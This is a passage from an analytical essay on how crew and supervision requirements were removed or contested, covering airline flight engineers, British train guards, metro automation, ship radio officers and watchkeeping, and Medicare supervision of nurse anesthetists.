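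The best evidence for ALPA's position came from confidential incident reports. Two-member crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-member crews, and the Task Force's own analysis confirmed this. When three-member crews reported near-collisions in which they saw the other aircraft in time to act, the third member saw it first 37 percent of the time, about what one would expect if all three looked equally well. This figure does not measure how often the pilots would have seen the aircraft a moment later.

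The Task Force gave these reports little weight because they were voluntary and unverified, and because accidents and violations did not show the same pattern. It was right about the reports' quality, but accidents were too rare to confirm or rule out the pattern. It answered ALPA with a federal study of landing accidents in which the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of twelve cases, but a study of accidents leaves out the cases where a warning worked. The argument about sudden illness was weaker still, since no fatal accident on a scheduled US airline had followed a known case of crew incapacitation.

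On the whole, the evidence supported the finding that two pilots could fly these aircraft safely, but it gave much weaker support to the claim that a third crew member would add nothing. The Task Force reasonably thought that better air traffic control, collision warnings and fewer interruptions would do more for safety than adding one.

### The third seat disappears

ALPA's leaders accepted the report, as they had promised. United's pilots went further, ratifying a contract in August 1981 that allowed two pilots on the 737 and whatever crew the FAA certified on the 767. Congress had deregulated the airlines in 1978, and fuel prices had risen sharply. An official of United's pilots' union said the third pilot "put us in a very unfavorable competitive position". Under regulation, pilots could expect rival airlines to bear similar costs, but now United could lose business to airlines that flew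 with two pilots.

Boeing had designed the first 767s for a crew of three and planned to certify that version in July 1982, followed by a two-pilot version in February 1983. After the report, it converted aircraft already in production to the two-pilot layout. The 757 nearly kept a third crew seat for its launch customer, Eastern, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Earlier 747s had needed a flight engineer, but the 747-400 entered service in 1989 with two pilots.

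Airlines kept flight engineers on older jets because the aircraft's certificates still required them. The job disappeared as airlines retired those jets, so no regulator had to abolish it. This made the change slower and less visible than the dismissal of the railroad firemen.

Computers took over most of the engineer's monitoring of the engines and the fuel, electrical and pressurization systems. They displayed faults to the pilots and corrected some of them automatically. The pilots took over the switches, which were now within reach of either seat, and had to decide what to do when the automation failed. ALPA had warned that this would replace physical work with mental work that time-line analysis did not measure. To replace the engineer's help in watching for other aircraft, the FAA was counting on a collision avoidance system it had chosen nine days before the Task Force reported. Airlines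 trained pilots to take control if the other pilot failed to respond properly to two spoken messages.

Fatal accident rates continued to fall as two-pilot jets replaced older ones, so the disaster some opponents feared did not happen. But the new jets also had more reliable engines and better warnings, and airlines improved how they trained crews to work together, so the decline should not be credited to the smaller crew. No airline flew large numbers of 757s or 767s with three pilots, so there is no comparable fleet to show what a third pilot would have added.

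## Train guards and metro drivers, 1968 to 2026

Guards on British trains, like flight engineers, disappeared mostly when new equipment arrived. On older trains, passengers slammed the doors by hand, and a guard or platform worker had to close any left open. On trains with sliding doors, the driver could close every door from the cab. Under driver-only operation, a passenger train has no guard responsible for safety duties. In 2016 more than 30 percent of British train journeys were on such trains, according to Jerry Alderson, a director of the passenger campaign group Railfuture.

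### What the guard did

In the steam age a British train had a driver, a fireman and a guard. The guard checked the doors, told the driver when to leave and looked after the passengers. If the train broke down, he walked back along the track to stop the next one from hitting it. Railways later gave most of these duties to the driver and added equipment so that one person could manage them.

| Guard's duty | What took it over |
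|---|---|
| Opening the doors | A control in the driver's cab |
| Checking that nobody is caught before departure | Mirrors, or cameras on the platform or train; platform staff at crowded stations |
| Confirming that the doors have shut | An interlock, which stops the driver from applying power while it detects an open door |
| Protecting a stopped train | Signals that detect the train, and a phone or radio link to the signaller |
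| Stopping the train if the driver collapses | A dead man's control |
| Informing passengers | Loudspeakers and passenger alarms |
| Leading an evacuation | The driver, until help arrives |

The driver is well placed to open the doors because he or she knows whether the whole train is at the platform. Closing them is riskier because the driver has to see every door. Alderson noted that cameras may show more of a long curved platform than a guard could see. The last duty in the table is the hardest to automate because frightened passengers in a tunnel may need someone to lead them out.

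### The Bedford to St Pancras dispute

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations. One person in the cab worked the doors and started the train, while other Underground lines still had guards. A minister told Parliament that management and unions had agreed in principle in 1983 to extend one-person operation to the whole network (Hansard, 1985), but the Railway Inspectorate had to approve any alterations to the trains and stations. The last guards left in 2000.

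British Rail, the state-owned national railway, designed new electric trains for the Bedford to St Pancras line so that a driver could run them alone. Most of the £154 million scheme was ready in May 1982, but the 48 trains stayed in sidings because the unions had not agreed terms. According to the government's account in Hansard (1983), driver-only operation had been part of the 1981 pay settlement, and the two sides then spent a year arguing about what the unions had promised. In September 1982 an arbitrator, Lord McCarthy, proposed keeping the guards for six months on other duties. The guards' union accepted the principle and later accepted an offer of extra pay for staff whose responsibilities would change.

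ASLEF, the drivers' union, held out for more. The Conservative MP for Bedford said in a parliamentary debate that it wanted £7 a shift and would probably get £6. Only Conservatives spoke, and they blamed the unions for the delay. Hansard (1982) records the minister's estimate that interest on the idle investment came to £150,000 a week, though he added that building the line later might have cost more. At £6 a shift, £150,000 would have paid for 25,000 driver shifts, far more than 48 trains could need in a week. British Rail was probably thinking of the rest of the network, where a generous deal at Bedford would have made later deals more expensive. ASLEF gave way in March 1983 after British Rail withheld wages, according to a radio report listed by Learning on Screen as *One-man trains introduced on Bedpan line* (1983).

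Two years later British Rail proposed to phase out 1,760 of the country's 11,900 guards' jobs and save £27 million over five years. It told guards who lost their posts that it could find them other work, but it dismissed 147 guards in Glasgow during the dispute that followed. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain faces threat of rail strike over efficiency plan*, older types of train could not legally run without a guard. British Rail could therefore avoid the legal requirement by buying new trains.

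Driver-only operation spread through commuter services around London and Glasgow, then almost stopped after the government privatized the railway in the mid-1990s. Passenger numbers were growing, and the new companies did not want long strikes. In 2011 a government-commissioned review by Sir Roy McNulty recommended making driver-only operation the default, with a second crew member only where there was a commercial, technical or other need, which would have shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wanted to keep the guard.

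### The Southern dispute, 2016 to 2018

In April 2016 Southern, which runs commuter trains south of London, told its drivers that new working practices would begin in four months. Drivers would close the doors, and guards would become "on-board supervisors" who helped passengers and checked tickets. Train companies called this driver-controlled operation because a second person would normally still be on board, although the train could now leave without one.

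The government supported the change and was spending £1,765 million on new trains with driver-operated doors, according to the UK government's *Government reassures GTR staff over jobs*. (GTR is Southern's parent company.) Companies promised not to cut jobs or pay. They expected to collect more fares, make quicker stops and cancel fewer trains for lack of a guard. Alderson suspected that each side had another motive. Guards earned more than £30,000 in basic pay partly because their strikes could stop the trains, and they would lose that power if trains could run without them. Critics doubted that companies would keep the promised second person on trains. A submission published by the Greater London Authority argued that the change was meant to let trains run with the driver as the only staff member.

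ASLEF's members rejected one deal in February 2017 and accepted another that November, by 731 votes to 193. Whelan (2017), the union's general secretary, set out the terms in *After 18 months myths, let's set the record straight on Southern rail*. Every train covered by the agreement would have a second person with safety training, including the skills to evacuate passengers, except in listed circumstances. These included sickness reported less than two hours before a shift, disruption that left the supervisor in the wrong place, and a supervisor having to leave the train to deal with an emergency. The company then had to put someone back on the train at the earliest opportunity. Drivers received 28.5 percent more pay over five years, including the ordinary annual rises.

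Southern had therefore won the right to run a train without a second member of staff, but the union had limited when the company could do so. The guards' union, the RMT, was not a party to this deal and fought similar plans elsewhere. At South Western Railway, it held 74 days of strikes between 2017 and 2020. It finally accepted a faster procedure in which drivers operated the doors, in return for a guarantee that every passenger train would keep a guard, according to BBC News' *South Western Railway train guard dispute finally ends*.

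### Dispatch risk with and without a guard

The main danger in dispatching a train is that it leaves with someone caught in its doors. In July 2015 a passenger at Hayes & Harlington station in London put her hand between closing doors, expecting them to reopen. The driver did not see her, and the train dragged her for about 19 metres before she fell. An interlock light in the cab had indicated that the doors were closed and locked. The driver and other staff wrongly believed that the light could not come on with a hand in the door.

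The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) used the case to review its records. In *Passenger accident at Hayes & Harlington station* (2016), its chief inspector counted eight main-line accidents in ten years in which dispatch was a factor. Drivers had dispatched four of the trains, guards two and platform staff two. Drivers therefore dispatched half the trains, although only about 30 percent of journeys were on driver-only trains. With eight accidents, a share at least that high would occur by chance about one time in five. The inspector said the sample was too small to compare the methods, and that he had found no evidence that driver-only trains could not be dispatched safely.

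The RMT listed ten accidents in five years, eight of them involving driver-only operation. Alderson replied that extending driver-only operation to the whole country would add only about one investigated accident a year. On his own figures the increase would be about three, because the eight accidents came from less than a third of journeys. But neither estimate is reliable, because the union's list is longer than RAIB's main-line count for twice the period and so must have included other kinds of accident or other railways.

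The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, examined data from 2010 to 2015. Its safety director, George Bearfield, said the risks were too low to show any meaningful difference between methods, so the methods were "equally safe", according to RAIL's *No difference in risk for DCO, says RSSB*. The Task Force on airline crews had made the same leap in 1981, when it found no difference and declared that there was none. Transport for London's figures from 2013 showed one door incident per 7 million passengers on driver-only trains and one per 4 million on lines with conductors, but the lines differed and "incident" was loosely defined.

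The low absolute risk matters more than the comparison. RSSB said in Rail Technology Magazine's *'No evidence' DOO services increase passenger harm, says RSSB* (2016) that nobody had died after being caught in train doors for more than 15 years. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with at most about 0.2 deaths a year. Even if driver-only trains accounted for all of that risk, extending them from 30 percent of journeys to every journey would raise it to about 0.7 deaths a year. At an illustrative £3 million per death, preventing all of these deaths would be worth £2 million a year, which would pay for fewer than 60 guards at £35,000 each. The estimate leaves out injuries and assumes steady traffic, but it would have to be many times too low for door deaths alone to justify thousands of guards.

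To examine Southern's arrangements for *GTR* (2017), an inspector from the Office of Rail and Road, the rail safety regulator, rode with a driver by day and night on a newly converted route. The camera images varied in quality but were all adequate, and the inspector recommended cleaning the lenses more often. Some stations fell short of the minimum lighting level of 20 lux, so Southern promised to use platform staff or other arrangements there until it had fixed the lights. The regulator also said that if the cab screens stayed on until the train reached about 4 mph, the driver could watch the doors as it pulled away, which a guard usually could not do.

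The regulator concluded that the system was lawful and could be safe "with suitable equipment, procedures and competent staff". Southern had to show that it had assessed and controlled the risks, but not that a guard would add nothing. Whelan objected in CIHT's *Rail unions reject train operation review* that the regulator had found only that driver-only operation "can be safe". When the chair of the House of Commons Transport Committee pressed Bearfield on the same point, he answered that the conditions depended on each location. Whelan's distinction is fair, but it applies equally to guards. RAIB reported that at Bushey in 2018 a conductor trusted the interlock light and signalled the driver to start while a passenger's arm was in the door.

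Such accidents have continued. In November 2024 an Elizabeth line train dragged a passenger about 12 metres at Ealing Broadway in west London, until another passenger and a member of platform staff pulled them free. The driver did not know that the passenger's hand was caught. RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026) noted that the standards for testing driver-only cameras did not require a realistic platform environment, and asked Transport for London to consider better camera views and technology that might prevent such accidents.

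### Access, assaults and evacuation

Much of the unions' case concerned issues other than doors. They argued that a wheelchair user at an unstaffed station needs someone to put out a ramp, that passengers are safer from assault with staff on board, and that a driver alone may struggle to evacuate a full train or may be injured in the accident. Some commuters had raised the fear of assault in 1985, in letters to newspapers about molesters and football hooligans.

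Dispatch statistics cannot settle these objections, because accident records don't show when a wheelchair user was unable to board. Station staff can provide ramps and some security, and London Overground increased its station staffing when it removed its remaining guards in 2013. But station staff cannot help on a train stopped between stations. At Clapham Common, on the Underground's Northern line, passengers evacuated a train themselves in an incident that RAIB later investigated. A second member of staff on the train might have calmed them, but a guard at the back of a crowded train might not have been able to reach them.

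The strongest argument for a second person therefore applies more to a long rural line with unstaffed stations than to a metro with staff at every stop. A rule that someone must be on board can serve these purposes without requiring that person to close the doors. South Western's guards accepted roughly this arrangement.

### The four grades of metro automation

Metro engineers classify automatic trains by what the staff still have to do:

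- Grade 1: a driver controls the train, and the signalling system can brake it if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal.
- Grade 2: the train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab works the doors, starts the train and takes over if something fails.
- Grade 3: nobody sits in a driving cab, but an attendant on board works the doors and handles emergencies.
- Grade 4: the train can run with no staff on board. Controllers watch it remotely and send people when it needs help.

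The Victoria line, which is grade 2, removed the guard and automated most of the driving, but left the driver to operate the doors and handle rare emergencies. RAIB found that staff in several accidents had struggled to switch quickly from a low mental load to a safety-critical task, a particular concern when automation does the driving. In February 2023 a train on the Northern line, also grade 2, dragged a passenger whose coat was caught in a door at Archway, according to Global Railway Review's *RAIB report reveals safety failures on Northern line* (2024).

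Lille, in northern France, opened a grade 4 metro in the early 1980s. London's Docklands Light Railway opened later that decade at grade 3, with an attendant who can move through the train and help passengers. At grade 4 the operator has to replace the driver's watch over the track as well as the driver's control of the train. The Office of Rail and Road's guidance on such trains has chapters on detecting obstacles, restarting a train that has stopped between stations, closing doors, communicating with passengers and handling emergencies.

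### Why old lines rarely become driverless

A new metro can meet these needs in its original design, and it has no drivers to displace. Engineers can build straight platforms with doors along the edge, which keep people off the track and open only when a train has stopped in the right place. They can also install one signalling system for one type of train and put an evacuation walkway beside the track.

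London's deep Tube lines lack most of this. Many platforms curve, leaving gaps between the platform and the train, and the tunnels are so narrow that passengers usually have to leave a stranded train through its end and walk along the track. Paris converted an old line, Line 1, to driverless operation in the early 2010s while it stayed open to passengers. Workers fitted platform doors at night, and for a time driverless trains shared the track with driven ones. But Line 1 runs mostly in shallow tunnels wide enough for two tracks, which makes evacuation easier than in London's single-track tubes.

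Boris Johnson promised driverless Tube trains in his 2012 campaign for mayor, and as prime minister in 2020 he wanted to make them a condition of government funding for Transport for London. A leaked Transport for London assessment that year put the capital cost of converting the network at more than £7 billion. After savings and extra revenue, the net cost would be £5.6 billion, according to CiTTi Magazine's *Autonomous London Underground network too costly, states leaked TfL report*.

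Drivers' wages are small compared with the investment. Drivers earned at least £55,000 a year, according to FulhamSW6's *Leaked Report Says Driverless Tube Trains Unviable*. At an illustrative rate of 3.5 percent, interest alone on £7 billion would be £245 million a year, enough to pay about 4,450 drivers at that salary. Pensions and other employment costs would increase the saving from removing each driver, but putting attendants on the trains would reduce it.

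Transport for London thought driverless trains could offer reasonable value as part of a complete upgrade of a line and its trains, but it found the case much weaker than for an upgrade that kept the driver. Grade 2 already provides precise, automatic driving, so most of the gain in speed and frequency is possible without removing the driver. The extra money for driverless operation mainly buys the wage saving and the platform doors, and the doors may be worth having for safety anyway.

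The pandemic funding deal nevertheless required a business case for driverless trains on the Piccadilly and Waterloo & City lines. Transport for London later abandoned the study after it reached the same conclusion as earlier ones, according to a news item reposted in Slashdot's *TfL Abandons Plans For Driverless Tube Trains*. Driverless lines would still be vulnerable to the strikes that supporters had hoped to prevent. A grade 3 line depends on attendants, and even a grade 4 line needs controllers and maintenance workers.

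Main-line railways are further from removing the driver, because their trains share tracks with many others and cross roads and open country. *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (Europe's Rail, 2026) reports that European researchers have tried driving trains from a remote control center, but their limited experiments still needed a second driver on board. It concludes that remote driving would make economic sense for passenger companies only if they could remove that second driver.

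### New York's subway crew bill

New York's subway still has a conductor as well as a driver on most trains. The Transport Workers Union's contract with the Metropolitan Transportation Authority requires the conductor, so the two sides could bargain the requirement away. In June 2025 both houses of the state legislature passed a bill requiring a conductor on any subway train with more than two cars (BillSponsor, *New York Assembly Bill 4873*, 2025). The bill would have protected the job from ordinary bargaining, as the state full-crew laws had protected railroad firemen's jobs. The union and other supporters argued that two-person crews made the subway safer and more reliable.

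Opponents, including business and transit research groups, replied in Reinvent Albany's *Groups Thank Governor Hochul for Vetoing Bill* (2025) that the vast majority of the world's subway systems use one-person operation. That is good evidence it can work, though many of those systems have straighter platforms or newer signals than New York's.

Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on December 19, 2025. In a veto memo quoted in amNewYork's *Hochul vetos two-person crews on NYC subways*, she said it would cost up to $10 million a year, reduce service and limit the benefit of new trains and signals. The $10 million seems to cover mainly the conductors the MTA would have had to add to trains that already run with one person. The figure is small because it leaves out the wages the MTA could save by removing conductors from the rest of the system, the kind of saving that divided the judges over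 the federal freight crew rule. My Hometown Today's *Hochul rejects union-backed $10M bill requiring two-person subway crews* pointed out that the contract still requires two-person crews, so the veto did not remove conductors from any trains. The MTA will have to negotiate with the union to run more trains with one person.

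## Ship radio officers and minimum crews at sea, 1979 to 2026

Merchant ships call at ports in many countries, so governments set most ship safety rules by treaty. They used treaties to require radio officers and later to remove that requirement, but they left the size of the rest of the crew mostly to the country whose flag the ship flies.

### The radio watch

The first wireless call for help at sea came on March 3, 1899, when a freighter rammed the East Goodwin lightship off southeast England, according to *Introduction / History* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. When the Titanic sank in April 1912, the Californian was close enough to help, but nobody aboard heard the distress calls because its only radio operator had gone to bed.

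Governments met in 1914 to write the first international convention on ship safety. IMO's *Shipping Emergencies* (1999) explains that they wanted both to prevent accidents and to improve people's chances of surviving them. The convention introduced a duty to keep a continuous radio watch. Later versions, known as SOLAS (Safety of Life at Sea), kept this duty, and large ships carried radio officers trained in Morse code to perform it. The radio officer, whose wages the shipowner paid, listened for other ships in distress, called for help if his own ship needed it, and repaired the equipment.

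In 1979 a conference on search and rescue asked the IMO to develop a new system, and governments added the resulting Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS) to SOLAS in 1988. It divides the radio officer's work among several devices. With digital selective calling, a crew member presses a button to send a coded message that identifies the ship and can give its position. Receivers on other ships and on shore sound an alarm, so nobody has to listen all the time. A satellite terminal can reach a rescue center from mid-ocean, where an older radio might have reached only a few passing ships. If the ship sinks too quickly for anyone to call, an emergency beacon floats free and transmits automatically.

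The system was phased in over seven years. According to the record of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1998), it came into use on February 1, 1992, ships built from February 1995 had to comply fully, and all other merchant ships under SOLAS had to do so by February 1999. An amendment to SOLAS takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object, and each country then puts it into its own law.

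The new rules offered alternatives to keeping a radio specialist on board for repairs. The US version, described in the Federal Register (1998), let an owner choose among carrying duplicate equipment, arranging repairs on shore, and carrying a licensed maintainer at sea. The number of methods a ship needed depended on its route. An owner who bought a second set of equipment and signed a repair contract could sail without a specialist.

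Two people on each ship still needed a radio operator's license, but they could have other duties. In an emergency, one of them had to operate the radio full-time, with the other as backup. A radio officer had always been free to do this, but on a ship without one, a deck officer may have to leave firefighting or navigation to do it.

### False alerts and other objections

It is much easier to press a distress button by mistake than to send a Morse distress message by mistake. By 1998 the IMO sub-committee on radio and rescue had a separate agenda item on false alerts and interference. Even if each ship rarely sends a false alert, false alerts can far outnumber real ones. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that 40,000 ships each send one mistaken alert every ten years and that 400 ships a year are really in distress. Rescuers would then receive 4,000 false alerts and 400 real ones a year.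 Manufacturers put covers over the distress buttons, and a crew that sends an alert by mistake is supposed to cancel it by radio.

Training was another difficulty. The trade news site MarineLink reported that the equipment was harder to use than the industry had first assumed, and that at least 250,000 officers would need training. An operator had to know which equipment and frequency suited each situation.

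The system also relied on other vessels having the same equipment. Many boats outside SOLAS did not, and they could not have alerted large ships if those ships had stopped listening on VHF channel 16, the old voice channel. The IMO therefore extended the listening watch on that channel until at least February 2005, and with the radio officer gone, the officer on the bridge had to keep it.

A later review, IMO's *Report of the Correspondence Group on the Review of the GMDSS*, concluded that the system had served mariners well, although some of its technology had not reached its full potential. The review judged the system as a whole, so it does not show whether keeping a radio officer alongside the new equipment would have made ships safer. Still, the case for removing the radio officer was stronger than the case for removing the third pilot, because satellites and floating beacons could do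 things that no radio officer could, and a receiver could perform the duty to listen without getting tired.

### How a ship's minimum crew is set

No treaty sets a minimum size for a ship's whole crew. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, issues a minimum safe manning document that lists how many people the ship must carry and what qualifications they need. Under the IMO's principles, the flag state should consider factors such as the ship's size, equipment and voyages, and the crew's hours of rest. The owner proposes the number, and the flag state approves it or asks for more.

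An owner who dislikes a flag state's crewing requirement can register the ship elsewhere. Registries earn fees from the ships they attract, so a flag state that insists on an extra officer risks losing the fee without making the ship any safer. An accident may damage a different country's waters. The Jambo, a small cargo ship, ran aground and sank off Scotland in June 2003, leaving 3,300 tons of zinc concentrate on the seabed. According to Professional Mariner's *Sinking off Scotland leads to questions about watch system*, the ship had a German owner and a German manager but flew the flag of Cyprus. Cyprus was therefore responsible for approving the crew.

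Port inspectors provide some check on this, but they normally check whether the crew matches the document, not whether the document is adequate. A small crew can also be reasonable on a well-automated ship, so low numbers alone do not prove that flags are competing to lower standards. But flags have a clear incentive to do so, and it is stronger than in the rail industry, where a company cannot choose its regulator.

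The number of watchkeepers matters most on small ships. If two officers alternate six hours on and six hours off, each stands watch for 84 hours a week. The international convention on training and watchkeeping (STCW) requires at least 77 hours of rest a week, which leaves 91 for work. Each officer has seven hours a week for paperwork, drills, maintenance and everything else. With three watchkeepers, each stands watch for 56 hours and has 35 left for other work. A two-officer ship can comply with the rest rules in theory, but almost any delay or extra port call will put it in breach.

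### Fatigue and lone watchkeeping

Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) examined collisions, near collisions, groundings and contacts from 1994 to 2003 in its *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004). It found that fatigue had contributed to 82 percent of the groundings between midnight and 6 a.m., according to the research review *Fatigue in the shipping industry*. Every grounding in those hours involved a ship with two watchkeepers, as The Pilot's *Watchkeeper Fatigue* reported. The investigators applied a fatigue model developed for aircrews to an officer on a typical small ship. The model predicted "dangerous" levels of fatigue within two to three weeks, even if he did no extra work between watches.

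The MAIB concluded that minimal manning and hard routines had made fatigue "endemic at sea", especially on short voyages, and asked the British maritime authority to take the findings to the IMO. The figures come from accidents, so they do not show how many ships with two watchkeepers made the same night passages safely. If nearly all small ships on these routes had two watchkeepers, nearly all the groundings would involve such ships whatever the cause. But the MAIB's explanation is plausible, and the individual cases fit it. *Horizon research project on fatigue a wake up call* recounts how the chief officer of the Jambo fell asleep and missed a change of course.

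After the Jambo sank, the MAIB estimated that absent or incapacitated watchkeepers caused more than six groundings a year in UK waters. It recommended an alarm on every ship that sailed with one person on watch. Such an alarm works much like the alerter on a train. If the officer does not respond for a set time, the alarm wakes other crew members.

An alarm was more attractive than a third officer because it cost far less. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an officer costs $100,000 a year, an alarm costs $500 a year, and a grounding costs $5 million. To justify the expense, the officer has to prevent one grounding in every 50 years of a ship's operation, and the alarm one in every 10,000 years. But an alarm doesn't give the other two officers more time to sleep, and a tired crew can switch it off.

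Some crews disabled the alarm. By 2023 the MAIB had completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts since the IMO first mandated the alarm in June 2009. Of these, 20 involved a disabled alarm, a sole watchkeeper at night or in poor visibility, or both, according to *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023). On the Danio, a cargo ship that ran aground, the master and the chief officer were the only deck officers and worked six hours on, six off. The MAIB found that the crew had permanently switched off a working alarm and had posted no lookout, and that the company had noticed neither in its own audits.

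The ship carried its officers, its alarm and its safety paperwork, but one exhausted man was alone on the bridge. The MAIB's chief inspector, Andrew Moll, told Riviera (2025) that people can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of trouble. In remarks that MarineLink published, he also pointed out that serious collisions and groundings of merchant ships showed no sign of declining. "Humans do not make good monitors", he wrote, and they will find other things to do if they have too little to occupy them. Adding another person with too little to do might therefore help less than one would expect from the fatigue figures, although it would allow more sleep.

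### Trials with one officer at night

The lookout rule is in the STCW code, so a flag state cannot waive it by approving a smaller crew. The lookout must give the task full attention and take on no duty that interferes with it. The officer in charge may be the sole lookout only in daylight and under certain conditions, according to the US National Maritime Center's published text.

In 1991 the IMO allowed trials in which one officer kept watch alone at night on ships that met special requirements. About thirty ships took part at first. The IMO later ended the trials, although early results suggested that a lone watch was at least as safe as the usual night watch and no more likely to cause pollution, according to AJOT's *Shipowners call for repeal of MSC Circ.733 prohibiting solo night watch trials*, a press release from a Finnish company that sells lookout technology.

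Accounts differ on how the trials ended. The company says the instruction to stop indefinitely came in June 1996. MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues* reported that the IMO had dropped the trials under pressure from several member states, then revived them until the end of 1997, when members would look at the results again. In either case, the ban remained in place beyond the 1990s.

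Despite their favorable result, the trials could not have shown that serious accidents would be as rare as before. If thirty ships each took part for two years, they provided 60 ship-years of experience. Even if there were no accidents in that time, by the rule of three the true rate could have been as high as one accident per ship every 20 years. The trials could have shown that the arrangement was workable, and perhaps how quickly a lone officer noticed other ships. Members who wanted to keep the second lookout did not have to show that it prevented accidents, because the existing rule stood until governments agreed to change it.

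In March 2023 the Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, asked the IMO to permit trials again. They argued that new detection technology might surpass human sight. The Dutch shipowners' association added that removing the night lookout would free a crew member for daytime work and reduce stress. That benefit depends on the crew staying the same size. Once the lookout is unnecessary at night, the owner can propose a smaller crew to the flag state, and the extra daytime help will disappear.

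Others wanted conditions on any new trials. The Nautical Institute's *IMO's Maritime Safety Committee* (2025) describes a paper that the institute, a professional body, prepared with Mexico and Nigeria. The paper proposed safeguards for trials that replace the second night lookout with technology. Several delegations supported the proposal, and the committee's chair linked the question to the rules then being written for autonomous ships.

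### The code for autonomous ships

In 2018, the IMO's committees began examining how their rules applied to autonomous ships, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). In May 2026, the Maritime Safety Committee adopted an international code for these ships, the MASS Code. It took effect for cargo ships on July 1, 2026, but it is not mandatory. Governments can try it out while SOLAS and the other binding conventions continue to apply.

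The text, in an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*, calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene when necessary. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) confirms that the master need not be on board. Remote operators on shore may control some or all of the ship's functions. They should be able to understand the system's outputs and to supervise and override the system, and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to grasp the situation before taking over.

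These provisions address hollowing more directly than the older manning rules did. They also require people to be always ready to take over from automation that usually works, a kind of monitoring Moll considers humans bad at. Whether operators have enough time will depend partly on how many ships each one watches, and the section on human oversight sets no maximum. Each ship needs its own manning document for the remote center, and a center that operates several ships needs a plan approved by every flag state involved. Adding a second ship to a center approved for one may require reviewing the original assumptions. The flag state, which the owner can choose, therefore still decides on staffing.

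Applicants must show a level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". How strict this standard is depends on the ship chosen for comparison. A well-rested remote operator might easily do better than the officers of the Danio, but the arrangement could still be less safe than a ship with three rested watchkeepers.

Governments disagreed about how far a remote center should count as part of the ship. The code permits a flag state to treat the center as directly associated with the bridge, and to consider applying the STCW training and watchkeeping standards to its staff. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience to decide whether a center on shore could be treated this way. According to the IMO report, the Cook Islands also asked how seafarers, particularly those from developing countries, would move to other work. The committee postponed detailed training guidance until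 after the code's adoption, and binding training standards until later still.

The committee plans to collect experience with the voluntary code before making it binding, but its working group ran out of time to design this phase and left the task for December 2026. Trials are already under way, and Japan has used four ships and two remote centers in one stage of its program. Under the current timetable, governments would adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force on January 1, 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036.

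## Physician supervision of nurse anesthetists and nurse practitioners, 1980s to 2026

In American medicine, work often passed to less expensive professionals, rather than to machines as it did on trains, aircraft and ships. The disputed mandate required physicians to supervise these professionals.

### Two professions and two sets of rules

A nurse anesthetist is a registered nurse with graduate training in anesthesia who gives the drugs, keeps the patient breathing and watches for complications during surgery. An anesthesiologist is a physician who specializes in the same work. Nurse anesthetists administer more than 58 million anesthetics a year in the United States, according to *Ohio Opts Out of Physician Supervision for CRNAs* (2026), published by their professional association, the AANA. A nurse practitioner also has graduate training, but examines patients, diagnoses them and prescribes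 drugs. There were 375,650 nurse practitioners in January 2026, according to KFF's *Total Number of Nurse Practitioners* (2026).

State law decides what both professions may do. In states with full practice authority, nurse practitioners can practice entirely on their own license. Other states require them to keep an agreement with a physician, or to work under supervision, for their whole careers. In 2026, 27 states and Washington, D.C. had full practice authority, according to *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state*, from Becker's Physician Leadership. The count was 26 states in April 2022, when Daily Nurse reported that New York and Kansas had joined.

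Nurse anesthetists also face a federal rule. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, pays hospitals and surgery centers only if they meet certain conditions, including that a physician supervise the nurse anesthetist. This requirement covers all of a hospital's patients, including those with other insurance.

The supervisor can be the surgeon instead of an anesthesiologist, and in many small hospitals nobody else is available. But a surgeon in the middle of an operation can hardly take over the anesthetic, and may know less about it than the nurse does. Supervision by a surgeon was therefore only partly effective as a safety measure from the start, although it did make a physician answerable for the patient.

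### The federal rule of 2001

In 1986 Congress authorized Medicare to pay nurse anesthetists directly, which made them possible competitors to anesthesiologists. The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which ran Medicare, kept its rule that physicians supervise them in 1992, because anesthesia was risky and no definitive study had compared care with and without supervision. In December 1997 it proposed letting the states decide whether to require supervision. It issued that change on January 18, 2001, two days before President Clinton left office.

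HCFA still had no definitive study. When commenters asked what had changed since 1992, it replied in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001) that it now considered a special federal requirement unnecessary. It had adopted the principle that staffing requirements should be removed unless evidence linked them to better patient outcomes. The Federal Railroad Administration later also reversed its position on train crews, but toward more regulation.

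HCFA concluded that the mandate had left no unsupervised cases to compare with supervised ones, because it covered every patient in participating hospitals. The agency rejected a randomized trial because patients would lose their choice of who anesthetized them.

The new Bush administration postponed the January rule twice, first by 60 days and then until November 14. Anesthesiologists had lobbied to keep supervision and welcomed the delay, according to AORN's *HHS Restores Physician Supervision Rule for CRNAs*. On November 13, the agency, by then renamed the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), withdrew the rule and issued a compromise.

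Supervision remained the default, but a governor could exempt the state by sending CMS a letter. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001) requires the governor to consult the state's boards of medicine and nursing, but not to get their agreement. The governor must also attest that the exemption is consistent with state law and in the best interests of the state's citizens. The exemption takes effect when the letter is submitted, as the Arizona Attorney General noted in an opinion on that state's letter. Unlike a large railroad that wants to run one-person trains, a governor doesn't have to show an equivalent level of safety.

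The compromise had a practical justification. Some states might have written their laws assuming that Medicare would keep requiring supervision, so a sudden repeal could have left them with less oversight than their legislators intended. CMS also promised that another federal agency would compare outcomes in states that opted out with those in states that did not.

### Which states opted out

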